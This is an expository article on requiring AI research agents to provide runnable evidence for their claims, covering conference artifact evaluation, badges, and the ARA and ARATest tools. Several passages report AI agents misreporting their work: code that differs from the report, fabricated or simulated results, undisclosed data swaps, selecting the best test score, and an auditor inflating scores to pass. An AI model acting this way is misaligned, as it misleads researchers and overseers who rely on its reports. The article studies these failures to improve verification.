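# Requiring AI research agents to deliver executable evidence for their claims

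## Research agents, artifacts and how conferences check them

Under an artifact standard, a research claim is accepted only if the author supplies, along with any written report, something a checker can run, usually the code and data behind an experiment. The checker may be a person, a program or another AI agent. Computer science conferences have run voluntary checks of human authors' code since 2008, a practice now called artifact evaluation. The case for a stricter rule has become more pressing because AI agents run experiments and write up the results faster than people can check them.

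In 2026, an AI agent modified the code of a published method for estimating treatment effects and reported that the method's error on the IHDP benchmark had fallen from 0.1829 to 0.1539. IHDP combines records from an infant health trial with simulated outcomes, so researchers know the true effect of the treatment on every child and can measure how far a method's estimates stray from it. The agent attributed the gain to propensity features (the estimated probability that a child received the treatment, given to the model as an extra input) and to combining the estimates of several models.

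A reader can judge this claim from the text, where the figures are precise, the technique is familiar and a gain of about 16% is believable, or can open the agent's repository and read or run what is in it. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used an auditing program to compare agents' reports with their code. In this case, the evaluation code implemented a different technique, built on an S-learner, in which a single model takes the treatment as another input. A reader could not have found this mismatch from the report alone.

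The same system also reported raising AUROC, a measure of how well a detector ranks true cases above false ones, from 99.31 to 99.42 on the Anchorage benchmark. The two claims look equally good on the page, but for this one the auditing program reran the official evaluation and got the same 99.42.

### What a research agent leaves behind

A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs experiments or analyses and reports its findings with little human direction. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), uses the term more loosely, for any system driven by a large language model that carries out at least one stage of research and picks its own next action within that stage. A program that only proposes hypotheses would qualify, but it would have no results to check, so the artifact standard mostly concerns agents that run experiments or analyses.

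AutoSOTA, the system behind both claims above, runs a lot of code. In *AutoSOTA*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe eight cooperating agents that take a published machine-learning paper, get its code working, and then try to beat its main score ("SOTA" stands for state of the art). The figures in the IHDP case give a gain of 15.86%, the same gain Li and colleagues list for a method called CausalPFN, so the agent was very likely improving that method.

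AutoSOTA first starts a container, a sealed copy of the software environment, and runs the paper's unmodified code in it. It records the score from that run in a ledger as iteration zero, because published scores often differ from what the code produces on another machine. The agents then write notes on how the code works and what they must not change, and list at least ten ideas. In each round they choose an idea, save a snapshot of the code, make the change, run the evaluation, fix what breaks and record the new score in the ledger. At the end, the system restores the best version, evaluates it once more, and exports the code with a container image that can run on another machine.

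The whole process takes about five hours per paper. Li and colleagues report that AutoSOTA beat the original method on 105 of 125 papers, by nearly 10% on average. They included only papers with public code, and dropped any whose software would not install or whose main experiment needed more than four hours of GPU time.

A research agent produces a report and a good deal of other material, which is called the artifact. *A Retrospective Study of One Decade of Artifact Evaluations* (Winter, Timperley and colleagues, 2022) adopts the definition used by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society that publishes many of the field's conference proceedings. Under that definition, an artifact is a digital object that the authors created for use in the study or that the experiment generated. Examples include software, scripts, input data, raw measurements and the programs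 that analyse them. For a research agent, the artifact behind a claim comprises the code, data, configuration, software environment and outputs, including AutoSOTA's ledger and snapshots. It excludes the agent's prose, which the artifact has to support.

Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable research systems and found that developers had released code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. A seed is a number that sets a program's random number generator so that the program makes the same "random" choices each time it runs. Ding and colleagues use the term "verification gap" for the difference between what such systems can produce and what anyone can confirm.

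Two proposals from 2026 would close this gap. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) would replace the narrative paper with a package that other agents can execute. The package's four layers are the scientific logic, the code with full specifications, a record of the paths explored (including the failures), and the raw outputs that ground each claim. In this format, every claim comes with its scope and a description of what would disprove it, but no program decides whether the evidence passes. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) builds on the format with a tool, ARATest, that adds such a program. Both proposals concern the form of a research output, whereas an artifact standard is a rule about acceptance. Experience with anything close to such a rule comes from conferences for human authors.

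### Where artifact evaluation came from

In 2008 SIGMOD, the annual conference of the ACM's group on data management, became the first database conference to offer to run its submitters' programs. Manolescu, Afanasiev and colleagues explain the organisers' reasoning in *The Repeatability Experiment of SIGMOD 2008*. A chemist can describe reagents, equipment and temperatures closely enough for another laboratory to repeat the work, but software is too complex for that. Even if a paper describes the core of an algorithm, the results may depend on a compiler setting that no one thought to mention, so the practical remedy is to supply the program and the data.

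SIGMOD made participation voluntary because some authors could not release code or data for intellectual property reasons, and the outcome did not affect whether a paper was accepted. If a paper passed, its published version included a sentence saying so. Authors took part for 288 of the 436 submissions. Under SIGMOD's published requirements, the committee had only to establish that the code exists, runs correctly on well-defined inputs and performs compatibly with the paper. One author objected that rerunning a deterministic program would never reveal that it was wrong. The organisers replied that they did not intend to judge experiments right or wrong, but wanted to know whether another person who ran the code would get similar results.

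Artifact evaluation under that name began in 2011 at ESEC/FSE, a software engineering conference. *The Real Software Crisis*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM by organisers of several early committees, complains that conferences in their field judged software by its authors' prose, which often gave a partial and sometimes "overly rosy" view of the work. The plan to evaluate artifacts met more resistance than the organisers had expected. To get it approved, they took artifacts only for papers that had already been accepted, and the committee's findings could not reverse an acceptance. That year, 14 artifacts were submitted for the 34 accepted papers, and seven met or exceeded expectations.

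The committee judged an artifact against the "expectations" set by its own paper, not against a general idea of good software. If the paper claimed a compiler for Java, evaluators could reasonably test it on any Java program, but if it claimed to handle only programs without loops, they could expect no more than that. The first committee graded on five levels, from greatly exceeding expectations to falling greatly below them. Later committees found this scale too fine and switched to pass or fail.

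Artifact evaluation spread quickly. *Artifact Evaluations for Stronger Research Results* (Beyer and Winter, 2025) charts twenty conferences in software engineering and programming languages that had adopted it by 2023. Authors also took it up, though unevenly. At PLDI, a leading programming languages conference, about 90% of eligible papers in 2020 came with artifacts, according to Winter and colleagues.

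### How a round of evaluation works

Details differ between conferences. EuroSys, a large computer systems conference, is a useful example because ten people involved in running its evaluations documented the process. *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys* (D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues, 2025) covers the editions from 2021 to 2025.

The evaluation chairs post a call for artifacts and recruit a committee while reviewers are still reading the papers. Committee members nominate themselves, and most are graduate students or early-career researchers. The chairs aim for three or four independent reviews of each artifact.

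Once their paper is accepted, authors have a short time to submit the artifact, 13 days in 2025. They choose which badges to apply for and upload the packaged artifact, the accepted paper and a document called the artifact appendix. In the appendix, the authors list the hardware and software the artifact needs, the main claims of the paper that it supports, the experiments behind those claims, and how to compare new results with the printed ones. Evaluators work from this list. The reviewers who judged the paper don't contribute to it, even though they may have had quite different ideas about which results matter most to the argument. D'Elia and colleagues write that committee members asked authors on multiple occasions why they had left out parts of the paper that looked important.

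The next phase, "kick the tires", lasted a week in 2025. Evaluators look for anything that would prevent the evaluation later, such as missing instructions, a remote login that fails, or a processor that nobody on the committee can access. The chairs can then move the artifact to someone better equipped or ask the authors for what is missing.

Evaluators then begin the full evaluation, running the experiments on their own computers, on academic or commercial cloud services or, where the hardware is rare, on the authors' machines over an anonymised connection. Evaluators and authors can talk throughout, via a submission system that hides the evaluators' names. Authors receive each review as soon as an evaluator files it and may repair both the artifact and the appendix until the deadline, so an artifact that fails at first can still pass. The organisers designed the phase to be "collaborative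 rather than adversarial".

Evaluators finally decide whether to award each badge the authors requested, and they resolve any disagreements through discussion. In 2025, authors received the decisions about twenty days after submitting. Authors deposit the artifact in a permanent archive and attach the appendix to the final paper, which displays its badges on the first page.

### The three badges

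In 2011, ESEC/FSE gave a single "artifact evaluated" badge to the papers that passed. OOPSLA, a programming languages conference, introduced a badge in 2013 that required an artifact to be consistent with the paper, complete, well documented and easy to reuse. Beyer and Winter point out that combining these requirements is a problem because a rough prototype may be hard to build on but still good for checking a result. The ACM later split the qualities into separate badges, and systems and security conferences commonly award three of them. USENIX Security's *Badges*, a guide for authors at a large security conference, has the plainest definitions.

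The Available badge means that the artifact is stored in a permanent public archive under a stable reference. It does not require the code to work or anyone to have tried it. USENIX Security now requires this badge for every accepted paper.

To award the Functional badge, the committee checks whether the documentation is good enough for a reader to use the artifact, whether the artifact includes all the key components described in the paper, and whether the software runs with the supplied scripts and data.

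The Reproduced badge is the closest to the artifact standard. To award it, committee members must themselves obtain the paper's main results using the authors' artifact. Their figures must fall "within an allowed tolerance" of the paper's, close enough for the main claims to hold. About 28% of the papers that EuroSys accepted from 2021 to 2025 earned the badge.

The ACM treats the badges as independent, so a paper can carry any combination of them. Conferences sometimes add conditions. For example, the EuroSys 2021 rules, preserved in sysartifacts' *Available Badges*, allowed a Reproduced badge only for an artifact that was also functional.

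In May 2020 the ACM swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated", so older badges need careful reading. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), the National Information Standards Organization had recommended that computing match the usage of other sciences.

| What another team did | ACM term before the change | ACM term since |
|---|---|---|
| Got the result using the authors' own artifact | Replicated | Reproduced |
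| Got the result using an artifact it built independently | Reproduced | Replicated |

A "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 thus certifies roughly what a "Results Reproduced" badge certifies today. Using the authors' code is a very different check from starting from scratch, which may well avoid any mistakes in that code. A third word, "repeatability", is also used inconsistently. The ACM keeps it for authors who repeat their own measurements, but the article in Communications of the ACM applies it to outsiders who check a paper's claims, usually by running the bundled software. The word "rerun" avoids this confusion. It means executing the supplied code in its stated configuration and comparing the output with the reported result, which is what the Reproduced badge now certifies.

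### The argument for requiring artifacts

At most of these conferences, authors who skip artifact evaluation lose only the chance of a badge. The artifact standard would make the check a condition of acceptance and apply it to research agents. Assembled from the reasons that advocates of artifacts give, the argument runs:

1. Authors can supply executable evidence for the claims that matter. Executable evidence is an artifact tied to a stated claim, together with a procedure whose outcome could contradict that claim.
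2. A written report alone is too weak a ground for accepting a claim.
3. A successful rerun is good reason to believe the claim.
4. A failed rerun is informative about the claim.
5. Checking is affordable.
6. False evidence is hard to pass off as true.

Conclusion: research agents should have to deliver executable evidence, and a claim that comes without it should not count.

Several of these premises predate research agents. The article in Communications of the ACM contains a version of premise 2 in its complaint about prose, and a version of premise 5 in its description of rerunning a bundled artifact as inexpensive and easy. The article also limits its demand, which bears on premise 1. It asks for backing only where a paper makes or implies "claims that require software", and would still welcome theoretical papers that have no artifact. A compulsory rule needs a similar boundary, because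 otherwise it would shut out any important claims that cannot have executable evidence.

The standard depends on both premises 3 and 4, which cover the two results a checker can get. If a successful check meant little, accepted claims would be marked as reliable without good evidence. If a failed check meant little, because sound work often fails to run on someone else's computer, the rule would reject good research along with bad.

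Premise 5 depends on how fast agents produce papers as well as on how much work each check takes. AutoSOTA spends about five hours on a paper, while evaluators on the early committees reported spending one to two days on an artifact. A check that is practical for a conference with fifty papers a year may be impractical for an agent that produces fifty in a fortnight, unless machines do most of the checking.

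Premise 6 has the least historical support. Artifact evaluation developed among authors and evaluators who cooperate, and D'Elia and colleagues acknowledge that it often requires some trust in the authors, especially when the artifact is hardware that evaluators can access only remotely. Authors had little reason to deceive evaluators for a badge, because their papers had already been accepted. Under the artifact standard, acceptance itself would depend on the check, so an agent optimised to get claims accepted would have an incentive to pass it in whatever way is easiest.

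## What counts as executable evidence, and which claims can have it

Premise 1 of that argument is that authors can supply executable evidence for the claims that matter. Executable evidence needs three parts: a stated property that could turn out to be false, a procedure that runs, and a rule for comparing the output with the claim. A code repository is not enough by itself, because a checker could run every script and still not know which output bears on which claim, or what output would count against it.

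SPLASH's *Call for Artifacts*, which contains the 2026 rules for the programming languages conference OOPSLA, already recommends that human authors list every claim in the paper, give the commands that test each one, and state how far a new result may differ from the printed one. In its example, a paper claims that 970 of 1,031 benchmarks pass, and the authors warn that as few as 930 may pass in a virtual machine because the program runs more slowly there. An evaluator can then accept the claim after counting 940 passes, but has grounds to question it after counting 900. The evaluator still has to judge whether the allowance is reasonable.

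The comparison rule is easy to forget. SPLASH's list of common problems includes artifacts that ran and produced the output behind the paper, but gave evaluators no way to compare that output with the paper. Some generated a list of program warnings without documenting which were false alarms. Evaluators can run such an artifact, but no result could count against the paper. Authors also need to set the rule before they see the output, because otherwise they can pick a tolerance that the result satisfies.

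### From a log to a reimplementation

Research agents leave behind several things that a reader might accept as evidence, and some require much more trust than others. The weakest evidence is a log of the agent's prompts, tool calls and outputs. A checker can see what the software recorded and in what order, but has nothing to run and no property to test. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, give the example of an agent that reports an accuracy gain of 4.2 percentage points when its experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. The log contains the evidence against the claim, but a reviewer might have to search hundreds of recorded events to find it. Yin, Du and colleagues propose storing each claim as a separate record, linked to the table row and value behind it and to the result of any check, so that a short program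 can compare the claimed number with the logged one.

Logs are also easy to misread. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) describes a workbench for saving and sharing AI research sessions. Its developers tested it on a session that contained a wrong first result, a reviewed correction, a later revision that nobody reviewed, and a planned step that never ran. A careless reader could take the plan as proof that the step ran, or assume that the review covered the later revision. However carefully they read, readers also have to trust that the log is complete and genuine.

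A script that redraws a figure from stored numbers meets all three parts of the definition, but only for the modest claim that the figure follows from those numbers. The checker still has to trust that an experiment produced the numbers, because the figure would match just as well if an agent had invented them.

In a rerun, the checker runs the experiment and learns whether the supplied code and data produce the reported result (unless someone has hard-coded the output). The checker still trusts that the code does what the report describes, that the data are sound, and that the score measures the right thing. In one test by the *AIPOCH Open-Science* developers, running a saved script on a fixed input reproduced two saved tables byte for byte. This shows that the script and input produce those tables, but the analysis could still be wrong. In the IHDP claim, a matching number would not reveal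 that the code implemented a different technique from the one in the report.

A fresh run uses seeds, cases or data that the author did not report, to check whether the result holds outside the conditions the author chose. *From Prose to Properties* includes fresh runs of MMD-FUSE, a published statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The researchers required the test to detect a difference at an average rate between 0.13 and 0.23, a range they had chosen for the study. The average over three runs was 0.2075. One seed gave 0.235, which is outside the range, but the claim still held because it was about the average. As a control, the agent running the experiment shuffled the data labels, which should remove the difference, and the detection rate fell to 0.075.

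Another of these tests showed that the MMD-FUSE paper and its code use different values for a setting called the temperature. Switching to the paper's value lowered the detection rate by about 0.04. Rerunning the released code in its own configuration could not have revealed the mismatch.

A checker who relies on a fresh run has to trust that it really differs from earlier runs. When agents ran the MMD-FUSE tests without human review, three of the four batches that passed had reused a seed or row order already present in the artifact. The checker also has to rely on the author's code.

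An independent reimplementation, which the ACM now calls replication, removes that dependence because someone writes new code from the description alone. If the result is the same, a bug in the original program is unlikely to explain it. But the checker now relies on the description, and a mismatch is hard to interpret because the fault could lie in either program or in something the description left out. Agreement has limits too. ARATest compared two helper functions with separately written versions on 46 inputs and still recorded the outcome as inconclusive, because the programs might differ on an untested input.

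### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant can check a claim about every input at once. Lean, the best-known example in recent AI work, is a programming language in which an author writes definitions, a theorem and its proof. Lean then checks every step of the proof. The theorem is the property, running Lean is the procedure, and the comparison rule is whether Lean accepts the proof, so nobody has to choose a tolerance or match the author's hardware.

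One recent case concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $\delta > 0$. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that takes only $2^{o(n)}$ steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. OpenAI published the manuscript and a Lean formalization. A day later, Anthropic released *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which presents a refutation found by an internal Claude model and also formalized in Lean.

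A proof of this kind can give people good reason to believe a result before they understand it. The online listing for Anthropic's paper labels the text as primarily AI-generated and rates human understanding as "some parts". OpenAI's AI produced a proof of another theorem, on quantum parallel repetition, ten years after Henry Yuen had proved a weaker form. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen wrote that he presumed the new proof was correct, citing the reported Lean formalization, but would need time to digest it.

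Lean confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person must still check that the formal statement means the same as the prose (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). Szeider made that comparison in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that OpenAI's formal statement expresses the intended result correctly, but with a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. The weaker bound is still subexponential, so it also refutes the hypothesis. However, Lean did not check the main theorem exactly as printed.

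Szeider also calculated from the paper's parameters that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The formal result is therefore no evidence that anyone can now solve practical 3-SAT problems faster.

Checking that a formal statement matches the claim in prose is easier when someone other than the author wrote the prose. OpenAI's AI also produced a proof that a smooth fluid at rest can develop a singularity in finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI presented it as a proof of statements "C" and "D" in the official Millennium Prize problem, and formalizing and verifying it took a further 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra. Readers can therefore compare the Lean theorem with the official problem's wording, which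 OpenAI did not choose.

OOPSLA already has a routine for this work. SPLASH suggests that evaluators find each of the paper's theorems in the code, look for undocumented assumptions and unfinished steps (in Lean, an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof), and check that the formal definitions exactly match the paper's. The committee does not evaluate proofs on paper, because it lacks the time and expertise.

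### The Agent-Native Research Artifact

Most claims by research agents are about experimental results, which no proof assistant can establish. *The Last Human-Written Paper* describes a four-layer package for such work, called the Agent-Native Research Artifact (ARA). Each layer is a separate folder, and the code comes with a reason for each setting and a list of software versions and seeds.

Each claim points to an experiment, which describes the procedure and the expected direction of the result, and each experiment points to its raw output. The exact results are stored only in the raw output folder, so a checker can give a verifying agent everything except that folder so that the agent cannot copy them.

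To show why prose is not enough, the ARA team used PaperBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning papers. Experts had listed 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 papers. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of these requirements, partly specified 50.2% and omitted 4.4%. Requirements for writing the code were the least well covered, with 37.3% fully specified. The most common gap was a missing hyperparameter, a setting such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. A language model did the labelling, so these figures are estimates. They also cover only the papers' text, and 15 of the 23 papers had a public code repository that might fill some gaps. Still, anyone reimplementing a method from its paper alone will probably have to guess many details.

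The team then tested whether the format helps agents reproduce results, using 150 tasks from those 15 papers. One agent worked from the ARA and another, running the same model, worked from the paper and its repository. A second model graded the output without knowing which agent had produced it. The success rate, weighted towards harder tasks, was 64.4% with the ARA and 57.4% without it. The ARA agent did better on eight papers, tied on five and did worse on two, and its advantage was largest on the hardest tasks.

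However, the setup favours the ARA. The team compiled each ARA from the paper, the repository and PaperBench's expert requirements, and then graded both agents against requirements from the same source. The agent without the ARA never saw those requirements. Some of the seven-point gain may therefore come from the extra information rather than the format, and the experiment can't separate the two. The format also didn't stop agents from making up results, which the grader caught in two runs without the ARA and one run with it.

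The ARA team also tested an AI auditor that reads the package without running any code. They planted five errors in each of 23 packages, and the auditor found 95 of the 115. It caught every claim that cited a nonexistent experiment, but only five of the 23 experiments that pointed to a nonexistent claim. In 17 packages it also rounded its average score up just enough to pass the acceptance threshold. The team suggests having language models list problems and using a fixed calculation to reach the verdict.

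### How ARATest turns a claim into a test

ARATest, the tool in *From Prose to Properties*, takes the verdict away from the language model. It adapts property-based testing, in which a programmer states a rule that should hold for every input (reversing a list twice restores it, for example) and a generator supplies inputs that might break the rule. To test a research claim *C*, someone first has to write a declaration that fixes three things:

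- The domain predicate, $P_C$, determines which cases may test the claim.
- The observation map, $O_C$, selects the measurements to read for each case.
- The relation, $Q_C$, is what must be true of those measurements, including how to treat rounding or uncertainty.

If $R(x)$ is the evidence for a case *x*, from either a stored table or a new experiment, the claim becomes:

$$\forall x \text{ such that } P_C(x):\quad Q_C\big(x,\, O_C(R(x))\big)$$

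In words, the relation must be true of the selected measurements in every case that the claim covers.

The relation can be true, false or undecided in each case. A claim about all cases is *violated* if the relation is false in any of them. It *holds* if the relation is true in all of them, and it is *inconclusive* if none is false but at least one is undecided. ARATest can also handle claims about a minimum number of cases, such as "better on at least three of five datasets". ARATest gives no verdict when evidence is missing.

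If a claim covers all cases, a single new failure would overturn a verdict of "holds", but no extra cases can overturn a violation. ARATest saves the failing cases, so anyone can recompute the violation from them alone.

For example, *LCA-on-the-Line*, a 2024 machine-learning paper, examines how to predict how well an image classifier will handle pictures unlike those it learned from. One obvious predictor is Top-1 accuracy, the share of ordinary test images for which the classifier's first guess is right. The paper's alternative, LCA distance, measures how bad the mistakes are by how far apart the guessed and correct categories sit in a tree of categories, so confusing two breeds of dog counts for less than confusing a dog with a truck. The paper claims that LCA distance predicts performance on four named datasets more strongly than Top-1 accuracy does. The table gives the reported strength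 of each correlation.

| Dataset | LCA distance | Top-1 accuracy | Difference | Covered by the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S | 0.903 | 0.275 | +0.628 | Yes |
| ImageNet-R | 0.883 | 0.140 | +0.743 | Yes |
| ImageNet-A | 0.839 | 0.094 | +0.745 | Yes |
| ObjectNet | 0.956 | 0.522 | +0.434 | Yes |
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.582 | 0.980 | −0.398 | No |

The domain predicate limits the claim to the first four datasets, the observation map selects the two correlations to compare, and the relation requires the LCA correlation to be higher. ARATest treats a difference smaller than half a unit in the last printed digit, here 0.0005, as undecided. The LCA correlation is higher by far more than that on all four datasets, so the claim holds.

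ARATest then checks ImageNet-v2, where the comparison reverses. Because the claim names its four datasets, the program reports the reversal as a documented boundary. If the claim had been about shifted datasets in general, the same numbers would have made it an overclaim. The verdict depends heavily on how the author words the scope, and an author could leave awkward cases out of it. The omission would be on record, but a reviewer would have to notice it.

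### How many claims ARATest could check

The researchers applied ARATest to all 243 claims in 33 existing ARAs. One AI agent wrote the declarations, and an AI reviewer checked whether each preserved the full meaning of its claim. Only 54 claims had a faithful declaration tied to usable evidence. Of these, 32 held, eight were violated, and 14 were inconclusive.

Two of the violations were errors in published papers, which the papers' authors have since confirmed. One paper claimed that APT, a method for shrinking and fine-tuning language models, trains the RoBERTa model 8.4 times faster than a competing method, but the training times in the paper's own table, 5,128.3 and 592.1, give a ratio of 8.66. A reader would have to redo the division to notice. Two more violations were smaller mismatches in the original work. The other four, half of the total, were faults in the ARA packages. For example,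 the software that converted one paper had swapped two column headings. Someone had to go back to the original papers to learn that these faults came from the packaging.

Rounding explains half of the inconclusive verdicts. One paper reported a gain of 21.8 points, from 57.3 to 79.1. Each of those figures could be off by up to 0.05, so the printed numbers cannot confirm the gain to one decimal place.

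These totals need considerable caution. The researchers designed ARATest's catalogue of relations while working with the same 243 claims, so its coverage of new papers may well be lower than 22%. No human expert checked the declarations. More importantly, nobody reran the experiments to get these totals. The verdicts rest on tables that the papers had already reported, so the 32 claims that held are only shown to agree with those tables, which is about as much as a redrawn figure would establish.

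A separate test compared ARATest with language models as judges. The researchers created 553 faults by altering cells in tables from two papers so that a claim became false. ARATest found all 553 and raised no false alarms on 19 valid controls. Given the same evidence, a language model found 342, and one with a calculator found 319.

The gap is smaller than it looks. A judge got credit only for identifying the planted fault, and in 127 of the first model's 211 misses it had correctly rejected the claim because of a different comparison. All three methods were also given a correct declaration, though writing one is much of the difficulty. The models' inconsistency is a clearer weakness. When each judged the same 504 sets of evidence five times, the first gave a consistent verdict on 396 and the one with the calculator on only 259. ARATest gives the same verdict every time.

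### Claims that resist execution

ARATest left 189 of the 243 claims unchecked. The researchers concluded that 123 of these needed another method of verification. They could not determine precisely what another 49 meant, 16 lacked usable evidence, and one needed an experiment that nobody had run.

Many claims at least look testable. When the researchers sorted 136 claims from 23 of the papers by their main assertion, 75% fitted one of ARATest's patterns for reported results, such as "A scores higher than B". Fewer met the requirement that a declaration cover the whole claim. For example, a program can check the comparison in "A beats B because it handles noise better", but it may not be able to check the explanation.

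Conceptual arguments are the clearest exception to premise 1. An agent might argue that a proposed definition of honesty is confused, or that a safety technique will stop working once models are much more capable. No program available today could produce an output that contradicts either claim. Formal proof helps only if someone can state the argument in mathematics, and even then people can still dispute the choice of assumptions.

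Qualitative findings can be partly executable. One of the PaperBench papers searched a language model for components linked to toxic text, and reported that the words associated with one component were mostly curses, while another's were a mix of curses and insults. A checker can rerun the code that extracts the words, but someone has to judge what the words have in common. The author could make a narrower claim testable by setting a rule in advance, perhaps that at least 80% of the words must appear on a fixed list of curses.

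Interpretations like this may matter more than their number suggests. In five PaperBench papers that the ARA team analysed closely, 8.6% of the requirements were about interpreting results, but the benchmark's experts gave the highest weight only to requirements of this kind. Some interpretations are simple rankings of methods, which a program can check easily, while others explain why a method works.

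When a run is one-off or needs a lot of computing, the evidence may be executable in principle but not by the checker. ARA's reproduction experiment left out eight of the 23 PaperBench papers because they needed too much computing or specialised infrastructure. ARATest considered six targets for unattended fresh runs and dropped three, which either had no public code or needed days of training or several large GPUs for each run. SPLASH lets authors supply small, representative inputs when a full evaluation would take too long. A small run can show that the method works as described, but it can't test an effect that appears only at full scale. Authors can also release a trained model so that others can rerun its evaluation without repeating the training.

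When a claim depends on special hardware, the authors can often give evaluators access to it. SPLASH mentions authors who paid for a cloud machine that evaluators could use anonymously. Private data are harder to work around. When all the data behind a major claim are private, SPLASH expects the authors to supply alternative data, and it does not accept a tool with no meaningful inputs. A good result on the substitute data shows that the tool works, but evaluators must still trust the authors for the original figure. Similarly, a checker can rerun the analysis of a physical experiment but not the laboratory's measurements.

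Money, access and better tools can reduce the obstacles of cost, hardware and privacy, but they do much less for a claim that no output could contradict. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, contains both kinds of claim. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. An agent doing that work can hand over the modified model and the test for a checker to run. But rerunning the test cannot settle the further claim that a better score means the model would stay honest in situations unlike the test.

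Premise 1 is therefore true of claims about what a computation produced and of theorems that someone has formalized, but it is too strong to cover all the claims that matter. If the artifact standard rejected all other claims, it would exclude many important conclusions and push agents towards questions that already have a score. A better rule would require executable evidence for the measured part of a claim and have the agent state its interpretation separately, as an argument for readers to judge.

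## Why a written report from an agent is weak evidence

Premise 2 is that a written report alone is too weak a ground for accepting a claim. Scientists have long accepted one another's claims on written reports, and most reviewers never run the code behind a paper, so anyone who wants a stricter rule for agents has to explain what is different about them. One explanation is that good prose of any kind now takes little effort to produce, so a reader can infer less from it about the work it describes. Another, specific to agents, is that their reports often describe something other than what they did.

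### Polish no longer signals care

Treude, Poskitt and Hoda (2026), in *Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI*, treat peer review as a problem of dividing scarce attention. Reviewers can assess the writing, motivation and literature review from the manuscript. Checking whether the method was implemented correctly requires setting up the software and tracing a pipeline of code and data, so reviewers often cut that work short or skip it. When good writing took effort, it was partial evidence of careful experiments, because authors who took trouble over the paper had probably taken some over the experiments too. Generative AI now supplies a coherent structure, a strong motivation and the missing citations with very little effort, even when the work is weak, while checking the substance still takes an expert's time.

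Bayes' rule makes the argument precise. Let *S* mean that the work is sound and *P* that the report is polished. A reader who sees a polished report should then update the odds that the work is sound as follows:

$$\frac{\Pr(S \mid P)}{\Pr(\text{not } S \mid P)} = \frac{\Pr(S)}{\Pr(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{\Pr(P \mid S)}{\Pr(P \mid \text{not } S)}$$

Suppose 80% of sound work used to come with a polished report, but only 20% of unsound work did. A polished report would then multiply the odds that the work is sound by four. If a language model raises both figures to 95%, this multiplier falls to one, and the reader learns nothing about soundness from the polish.

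The article is a position paper and contains no measurements of its own. Its argument shows only that polish no longer supports a claim, which is no reason to think the claim is false. Treude and colleagues warn that AI can produce well-documented, professional-looking artifacts that provide little evidence. They explicitly do not call for stricter mandates, but they want reviewers to spend less time on the prose and more on the artifact when a paper's claims depend on one.

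### Reports that differ from the work

Studies that compared agents' reports with their code and logs support premise 2 more strongly. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) built 201 open-ended research tasks from the themes of machine-learning workshops. They gave ten of the tasks to Claude Code, a coding agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In eight of the ten, the reported results were based on synthetic or placeholder data instead of a real experiment. In the case that Chen and colleagues traced in detail, the agent failed to get the experiment running, wrote code to simulate the results, and carried on. Agents did this even when instructed not to fabricate anything.

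Human reviewers caught some of these cases from the text because the numbers were implausible. One noticed that random sampling had scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. An AI judge that could also read the code and logs caught more. The human reviewers would have had no such clue if an agent had invented more believable numbers.

The figure of eight in ten comes from the AI judge and covers few tasks. In a further analysis, AI judges collected evidence of problems in ten papers from each of two systems, and people checked that evidence. The systems were the team's own agent and AI Scientist v2, which writes whole papers without human help. More than half of each system's papers contained faked results, and more than half described methods that the code did not implement.

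In the same benchmark, three models each wrote complete papers for the ten tasks, at a cost of $1.15 to $2.40 per paper. AI judges gave the models' papers average scores of 7.4 to 7.75 out of ten for clarity, but only 3.35 to 4.05 for soundness.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested AI Scientist v2 and another system, Agent Laboratory, for subtler faults than invented data. They created a task that no model could have seen in training, which was to sort strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. In one experiment they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a perfect classifier would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be a sign that something had gone wrong.

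AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in another. In five runs, it had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it generated itself, and the final papers sometimes left this out. It had not looked at the test labels, which Luo and colleagues had suspected it might do. Agent Laboratory also replaced the supplied data in two of its 20 runs and disclosed neither case.

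Another experiment tested how the systems choose which result to report. Researchers are supposed to choose using training and validation data and keep the test data for a final measurement, because picking the best test score inflates the result. Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the reversal, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. A reader of the resulting paper would see one good test score and would not know about the other four experiments.

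### Newer models

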